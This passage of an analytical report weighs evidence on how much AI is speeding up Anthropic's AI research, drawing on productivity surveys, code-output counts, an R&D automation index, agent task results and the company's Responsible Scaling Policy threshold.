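Applying this split to the 80% that METR attributes to AI gives 44% for AI and 36% for research compute, leaving 20% for other causes. These figures appear in Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post. Barlark also quotes an Anthropic researcher as saying that people were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", which supports the first step.

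The second step is weaker, because Tadepalli infers the growth in research compute from what a sensible company would do. His calculation assumes that each extra chip costs the same as the last, but Anthropic would have to buy more chips in a tight market, or take them from training or from customers. If the cost of an extra chip rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling of research compute, the company would add much less, and AI's share would be 80% instead of 55%. AI's share would also be 80% if the company had made less than a third of the ideal adjustment. Tadepalli finds such a slow response implausible, because dividing up compute is one of a frontier laboratory's main decisions.

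AI's estimated share of the acceleration also depends on the weight given to labour. A weight of 0.9 would nearly restore METR's figure, but Tadepalli points out that AI companies spend less on staff than on research compute. If spending reflects how much each input contributes, labour's weight should be below one half. Ho and Whitfill estimated that compute made up about two thirds of OpenAI's research spending. With a weight of one third on labour, AI's share would be about 27%.

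Part of the disagreement is about what "due to AI" means. In Tadepalli's account, Anthropic adds research compute because AI has made its researchers more productive. Without AI, it would have had neither the extra productivity nor the extra compute, so 80% could still be right as a causal claim. His lower figure is more useful for predicting a software intelligence explosion, in which the stock of chips is fixed. Researchers who became 1.9 times as productive would then make software progress only 1.4 times as fast.

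The same distinction affects the search for bottlenecks. Tadepalli thinks experiment compute looked sufficient because Anthropic could use more of it. If so, Anthropic's experience provides little evidence about whether compute would limit a laboratory that couldn't use more.

### Why people overestimate the help they get

People's reports of how much AI tools speed them up may be unreliable. METR (2025) randomly decided whether experienced open-source developers could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers thought it was making them faster. Today's tools are far better, so the slowdown is out of date, but people could easily still misjudge how much AI helps them.

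Participants in a later survey (METR, 2026) reported a median speed-up of 3x but only a 1.4x to 2x increase in the value of their work. Looking back, they put the increase in value at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026. Speed can overstate value because people use fast tools for jobs they would otherwise have skipped.

Anthropic's internal polls gave the largest estimates. In October 2026, employees voting with emoji on Slack said on average that the company's best model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that the evaluators treated these answers as very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into them and an individual's gain isn't the same as the company's.

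AI can speed up one task a lot while speeding up the whole job much less. Suppose coding takes up 40% of a researcher's time and AI makes it 12 times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before. A job that took 100 hours now takes 63.3 hours (3.3 for coding and 60 for everything else), so the researcher is only about 1.6 times as fast overall. Waiting for a training run or for another team's decision could reduce the gain further.

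The formula doesn't rule out the poll results, however. Labour worth 12 times as much would make software progress 3.9 times as fast. If training compute accounted for half of the earlier pace, total progress would be about 2.5 times as fast, which is within the 95% interval. The case against the polls therefore rests more on how people answered them than on the benchmark results.

Formal surveys have similar problems. An earlier Anthropic document reported a median uplift of 2x among heavy users and a mean of over 3x, according to wunan, a LessWrong user who doubted both figures. The mean can exceed the median by that much if a few people report very large gains. In May 2026, reviewers at METR (2026) found that another Anthropic survey provided little evidence about risk, citing its sample size, question framing and coarse answer options.

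OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. It reported median answers of 40% of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. If losing 40% of the staff exactly cancels the agents' benefit, the remaining 60% do the work of the whole team, an uplift of about 1.7x. Greenblatt's formula gives an uplift of about 1.3x from the compute answer.

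Both answers are much lower than the speed gains people report. They are also hypothetical, and they imply different uplifts. But asking people about giving something up makes them weigh the agents against things they value, which seems more informative than asking how fast they feel.

### Counting code and work that AI leads

Records of finished work don't depend on people's impressions, but they have to be converted into estimates of research progress. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, put this figure into several economic models. In all of them, coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output.

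Kwa assumed that each line of code was as useful and concise as before. If AI systems write longer programs for the same job, the true gain is smaller. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion. Even if he is right, doubling labour without adding research compute would make software progress only about 1.5 times as fast. Making it 1.9 times as fast would take nearly 1.8 times the research compute as well as the doubled labour.

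Anthropic's R&D Automation Index also measures how much of the company's research AI systems do, using a scale developed by Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI working with no human involved). The levels that matter most at present are AL3 and AL4. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at AL3 performs large parts of a task under close direction, while AI at AL4 completes most of a task from a general instruction under human supervision. Anthropic calls AL4 "leading" the work.

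Anthropic applied the scale to internal records, including Slack messages. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Most of the rest was at AL3.

The index doesn't measure time, so its 26% figure isn't a speed-up. If the work that Claude led took people no time, and everything else took as long as before, researchers could do about 1.35 times as much. They would gain more if Claude also helped with the rest, and less if supervision took a lot of time or if Claude led work that nobody would otherwise have done. The index is better evidence that the way people work has changed than that progress has doubled.

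Still, the growth of the index is striking. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly automates nearly all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes the remaining tasks are about as easy to automate as the first ones, which seems optimistic because so much research depends on judgement.

### Research tasks that agents fail

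Other evidence shows that AI systems are still far from doing research alone. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. GPT-5.6 Sol did similarly on one of the papers. Two cases are too few to give a reliable failure rate, and Anthropic was using stronger models by October. But they suggest that skill at building experiments doesn't guarantee research that experts accept.

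OpenAI's internal tasks show the same unevenness. Its agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those involving launching one, and 25% of those involving writing code for the systems that run finished models. Naam interprets OpenAI's results as nearly flat at the 80% threshold, but success on tasks of two to four hours doubled from 23% to 46%.

Even unreliable agents can save a lot of time when people check their work. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the researcher redoes every failure from scratch. At a 23% success rate, the average time per task is 0.5 + 0.77 × 3, or 2.8 hours, which saves only 6%. At 46%, the average falls to 2.1 hours, which saves 29% even though the agent still fails more than half the time.

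### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary safety rules, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, lists the two conditions for meeting it in the July 2026 version. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The doubling must also plausibly result from AI automating research rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

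In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than twofold. According to Brinsa, the confidential version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR used the private figures to calculate an acceleration of 1.97x on one leading indicator. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

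By early November, Anthropic had told investors in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against the policy.

The interval for the main estimate runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the data are too imprecise to show whether the factor is 1.97 or 2. The baseline is also debatable, because if Anthropic's progress in 2024 and 2025 was unusually slow, twice that pace might not be twice its fastest earlier pace. Tadepalli's objection affects the second condition, because faster growth in research compute could count as growth in "other inputs". However, the condition requires only that AI be a plausible cause, which is easier to show than that AI caused 80% of the acceleration.

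On 30 November, Amodei wrote that AI could not yet build its own successor but might be able to in the near future. Anthropic had postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of six weeks or more. It also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company can verify these dates. The delay will complicate the next measurement of Anthropic's pace, because postponing a training run makes better models arrive later even if AI is helping researchers as much as before.
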